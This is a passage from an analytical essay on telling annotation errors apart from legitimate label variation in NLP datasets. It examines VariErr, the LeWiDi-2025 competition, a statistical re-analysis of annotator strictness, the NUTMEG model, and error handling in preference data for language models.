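Removing the errors that annotators identified made both models worse on both measures. Removing the errors that language models identified raised F1 in all 24 combinations of detector, setting and trained model, but improved KL in only one, the RoBERTa result for Qwen-7B in the table. Zuo and colleagues emphasise the F1 gains and conclude that removing model-identified errors is better for training than removing human-identified ones.

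This is weak evidence against the human error labels, because nobody removed the errors from the crowd distributions used as the target. If a crowd splits 60% entailment, 35% neutral and 5% contradiction, and all the contradiction votes are misreadings, a model that has learned to avoid this mistake might predict 63%, 36.9% and 0.1%. Its KL divergence would be about 0.15, nearly as high as BERT's average with the uncleaned labels, whereas a model that reproduced the crowd's split exactly, including the mistake, would get the best possible score of zero.

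The equal weighting makes this worse. If an item has two labels, each gets 50%, and removing one raises the other to 100%. Removing any label, right or wrong, therefore trains the model to make more extreme predictions. KL penalizes these heavily on items where the crowd was divided, and ChaosNLI consists of such items. The row for Llama-70B before validation shows how strong this effect is. Llama-70B had given reasons for all three labels on essentially every item, so each label got a third of the weight and the training data did not indicate which answer was right. BERT still had a better KL when trained on this data than when trained on the labels people had chosen.

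The drop in F1, more than three points for BERT, is harder to dismiss because F1 does not reward spreading probability over all three labels. But F1 is also scored against the crowd's answers, even where those are mistaken, and EVADE should have an advantage in predicting them. The researchers had chosen its thresholds partly so that its labels would resemble ChaosNLI's distributions on the 500 training items, while VariErr's annotators judged explanations without any such target. Finding out which method is better at removing mistakes would require test items whose distributions had themselves been checked for errors. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that datasets recording both errors and legitimate variation are scarce.

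## What the distinction means for data that keep individual perspectives

A majority vote discards many errors without anyone having to identify them. The 129 labels that VariErr counts as errors had at most 221 explanations between them, so three or more annotators can have chosen at most 46 of them. Keeping only labels that at least three of the four annotators chose would therefore have discarded at least 83 of these errors.

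The same rule would have discarded the neutral reading of the Tommy item, the kind of loss perspectivists object to. But a dataset that keeps every label also includes the annotators' mistakes, and may present them as viewpoints. On the Tommy item, one annotator in four chose neutral and one in four chose contradiction, so anyone who sees only the labels will find two equally supported minority views.

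But careless cleaning can remove valid labels. Deleting every label that failed peer validation would have removed 236 labels, at least 107 of which had an explanation that its own writer upheld. Deleting the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspect would have removed 54 valid ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues write that they do not see high-quality data and variation as contradictory goals. One way to pursue both is to publish the withdrawn labels together with the judgments on them, so that users can decide what to leave out.

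Plank took a similar position in the May 2024 keynote, at a workshop on perspectivist approaches. On the closing slide, Plank called human label variation "signal", adding in brackets that annotation errors do exist, and urged researchers to stop modelling only the most frequent answer. The talk also showed that the boundary between variation and error is unsettled. Plank defined variation in contrast to errors, but the next slide listed lapses of attention among the sources of variation. Later Plank described "a continuum of plausible variation" and said that the field lacked both a theory and workable procedures for separating variation from error.

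VariErr classifies each label as either valid or an error, whereas Plank drew a continuum. Two of the four annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction on the preprints item, and two accepted the one for entailment on the "savor" item, counting annotators' verdicts on their own explanations. A scale based on approvals would put both labels at the same point. VariErr counts the first as an error and the second as valid, because only the second explanation was accepted by the annotator who wrote it. With a graded score, users would see that both labels are doubtful, but it would also bring back some of the vote counting that VariErr was meant to avoid.

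### A competition that uses only the first round

The problem has already come up in Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions for systems that model variation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which Plank and Peng helped to organise. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and NLI. VariErr was the NLI dataset, but the organisers used only Round 1.

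The competition had two tasks. In the first, systems predicted soft labels. VariErr's annotators could choose several labels, so a system had to estimate separately what share of them chose each one. For the Tommy item, the target was 75% for entailment and 25% each for neutral and contradiction. In the second task, systems predicted which labels each annotator chose. With four annotators and three labels, that made 12 yes-or-no predictions per item, and the error rate was the share that were wrong.

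| System | Error rate for individual annotators' choices | Average error in each label's share |
|---|---|---|
| twinhter (best on VariErr) | 0.124 | 12 points |
| DeMeVa | 0.228 | 19 points |
| Most frequent answer | 0.345 | 30 points |
| Random answer | 0.497 | 34 points |

Team twinhter, which came first on VariErr but third overall, trained a version of BERT on separate examples for each combination of text and annotator. DeMeVa gave a large language model ten examples of each annotator's earlier work. Both teams also gave their models the annotators' explanations. If these included explanations for the items to be predicted, the low error rates are less surprising, since an annotator who writes that the text does not give the maximum cost has almost certainly chosen the neutral label.

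These scores reward systems for predicting labels that annotators later withdrew. On the Tommy item, a system gains by predicting contradiction for the fourth annotator, who rejected that answer on rereading. The effect on the overall score is modest. The dataset involves up to 6,000 yes-or-no choices, and the 221 pairs that annotators did not uphold make up about 4% of them. A system that predicted exactly the labels that annotators stood by would have an error rate of about 0.04. Withdrawn labels can't explain the gap between twinhter and the baseline, but they will make up a growing share of systems' remaining errors as systems improve.

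Round 1 labels are still useful for predicting what a person will answer at the first attempt, slips included, and using a single round makes VariErr easier to compare with the other datasets. But Leonardelli and colleagues describe the second task as predicting individual annotators' interpretations, and a label that the annotator no longer defends is a poor example of an interpretation. The organisers could keep the present score and add another for upheld labels only.

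The same issue affects training. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Plank's group trains models to imitate each VariErr annotator. One method teaches a model to prefer the target annotator's answer over another annotator's answer to the same item, and the researchers call that other answer a "valid" alternative. Their training and test data contain 1,855 of VariErr's explanations. Annotators upheld only 1,712 of their own explanations, so the data include at least 143 that their writers did not uphold.

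### Individual readings or strict judges

How much this matters depends on what a withdrawal shows. In April 2026 Robert Chew, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter published *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the re-analysis of VariErr cited earlier. They used logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome, and let those odds vary by annotator and by item. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) of these differences on the log-odds scale. A step of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and an SD of 0 would mean no differences.

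| Source of the differences | Departing from the consensus | Rejecting one's own explanation | Accepting any explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who wrote it | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Annotator who judged it | – | same person | 1.08 |
| Particular pair of writer and judge | – | – | 0.48 |

The first model assumes that each item has one right answer, the label whose explanations received the most approvals in Round 2. Departures from that label depend more on the item than on the annotator. The second model follows VariErr in treating each annotator's later verdict as the standard, and departures from this standard depend more on the annotator than on the item. A typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations. The rate is about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more inclined to reject them, and about 2% for an annotator one standard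 deviation less inclined.

The researchers then added ambiguity as a predictor to both models. They call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label. Ambiguity multiplies the odds of departing from the consensus by 9.05, raising the probability from about 6% to 35%. But it multiplies the odds of self-rejection by 0.68, lowering the probability from about 8% to 6%. Chew and his co-authors conclude that annotators find their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree. In their view, disagreement in VariErr mainly reflects stable individual interpretations, and researchers should preserve it.

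The ambiguity results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they follow partly from the definition of ambiguity. If an annotator departs from the consensus and later upholds the label, the item has accepted explanations for two labels and so counts as ambiguous. On an unambiguous item, anyone who departed from the consensus must have failed to uphold their own explanation. Departures will therefore cluster on ambiguous items and self-rejections on unambiguous ones, whatever the sentences are like. The researchers acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations and do not claim that it causes errors.

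Oddly, the first model also scores each explanation twice, and the second score treats a label as correct if it differs from the consensus and the annotator who gave it rejects the explanation. The label Contradiction on the Tommy item would count as an error in the first score but not in the second.

The large differences between annotators do not depend on the definition of ambiguity, but they could also arise because some people judge their own explanations more strictly. The second model cannot test this because the writer and the judge are always the same person. The third model can separate the two roles because it covers everyone's verdicts on everyone's explanations. It shows that acceptance depends far more on who judges an explanation (1.08) than on who wrote it (0.13). The average explanation has about a 90% chance of acceptance, but only about 76% with a judge one SD stricter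 than average.

If some annotators made many more mistakes than others, their colleagues should also have rejected their explanations more often, and the figure of 0.13 suggests that they did not. Differences in strictness therefore seem to explain most of the variation in self-rejection better. If so, a slip that a strict annotator would reject as an error can count as a valid label when a lenient annotator makes it.

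The two explanations are compatible up to a point. A strict judge may have a stable view of how much a reader is allowed to infer, and the SD of 0.48 for pairs suggests that some annotators understand each other better than others. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* also gives evidence of stable habits. A classifier correctly identified which of the four annotators was writing 57% of the time from a single explanation and 96% of the time from a group of 50. But annotators are recognisable partly by how they write, for instance by the length of their explanations. They can also be consistently wrong. The re-analysis notes that two people may agree because both rely too much on shared words, and calls its results "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation.

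With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variation. A larger study could measure strictness by mixing explanations with known faults into Round 2. It could also ask annotators to judge some explanations twice to see how stable their verdicts are. Even assuming that each annotator has their own truth, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* classes momentary inconsistency as noise. There is therefore reason to look for errors in perspectivist data under either explanation of the variation, but the list of 129 errors depends on who did the judging.

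### Separating noise from group views without explanations

Most existing datasets have no explanations, and going back to the annotators is often impossible. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a statistical model that needs only the labels and some information about which group each annotator belongs to, such as an age bracket. It assumes that each group has one true label for each item. An annotator either gives that label or, in the researchers' terms, "spams", which covers honest mistakes as well as careless clicking. The chance that an annotator gives their group's label is

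θ + (1 − θ) × ξ

where θ is the annotator's competence, meaning the share of items on which they do not spam, and ξ is the chance that they hit the right label while spamming. An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise guesses between two labels would match their group 90% of the time. The model estimates competence and the groups' labels together. If people in one group consistently answer differently from everyone else, it can give that group its own label instead of marking its members down as unreliable.

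The researchers first tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label for everyone. But the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so real data should be harder. Small groups also need many labels. Five labels per item were enough to recover the view of a group making up 30% of the annotators with 92% accuracy, but even 15 were too few for a group of 10%.

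On real data, language models trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how different groups rate politeness than models trained on all the individual labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues read through the offensiveness examples and found that most were highly subjective. For instance, some annotators may object to vulgar words in an encouraging message, while others do not. Such differences need not follow age, gender or any other characteristic the researchers recorded.

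NUTMEG is much cheaper than VariErr, but it checks each label against others from the same group instead of checking whether the annotator's explanation supports it. It would probably treat the one neutral vote on the item about the bicycle that Tom "took" as noise unless others in the same group had also thought of theft. If most of a group misread a sentence, it would record the misreading as the group's view. It also would not help much with VariErr's own four annotators. If all four formed one group, a valid reading that only one of them noticed would look like spam, and if each formed a separate group, the model would have no other labels from the group to check against. NUTMEG suits tasks on which groups differ and each group has several annotators per item. For other tasks, a project could still use it to pick out suspicious labels and ask for explanations of those alone.

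### Preference data for language models

Plank's more recent work also argues for keeping variation in the data used to align language models. In a preference dataset, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, argues that preserving variation in such data is a "Selbstzweck", German for an end in itself. On this view, researchers should keep minority preferences because they belong to real people, even if doing so does not improve a model's accuracy.

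Xu and colleagues ask developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, so that the pool reflects the population a model will serve. They want datasets to include each annotator's preferences instead of an average. HelpSteer2, for example, at first gave only mean scores but now includes the individual ratings. They recommend collecting ratings and written evaluations as well as choices between two answers. When a system has to reach one decision, they suggest that it record the competing views, as courts publish dissents alongside a binding ruling.

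None of these recommendations explains how to find errors. The paper does distinguish errors from variation, and it cites a study of HelpSteer2 and another preference dataset, MultiPref. In that study, more than 30% of the examples showed disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those were pure annotation error. This is a good reason not to discard all disagreement, but a substantial number of examples could still be wrong. If 30% of examples show disagreement and a fifth of those are errors, errors make up 6% of the dataset.

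In an appendix, Xu and colleagues say that reliably separating errors from legitimate variation "remains challenging" and that explanations help but do not fully solve the problem. They cite VariErr as work that uses language models to uncover errors, although its error labels come from its annotators. The omission is understandable in a short position paper, but publishing individual preferences makes the problem more pressing. Averaging five ratings dilutes a misclick, but a model trained to represent each annotator may learn the misclick as that person's taste. Methods that give extra weight to small groups could magnify such mistakes further, because those groups have fewer other answers to offset them.

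VariErr's procedure would only partly carry over to preference data. In one of the paper's examples, a request for five blue cocktail recipes, one annotator prefers an answer that goes straight to the recipes and another prefers one with a friendly introduction. Either could give a reason and confirm it a month later. If someone had chosen an answer because they thought the other contained only four recipes, they could discover the mistake on rereading. But an annotator who preferred the introduction in May and finds it tiresome in June has not necessarily made an error in either month. A second round for preference data would have to ask people whether they had misread something or changed their minds, which VariErr's annotators never had to say.
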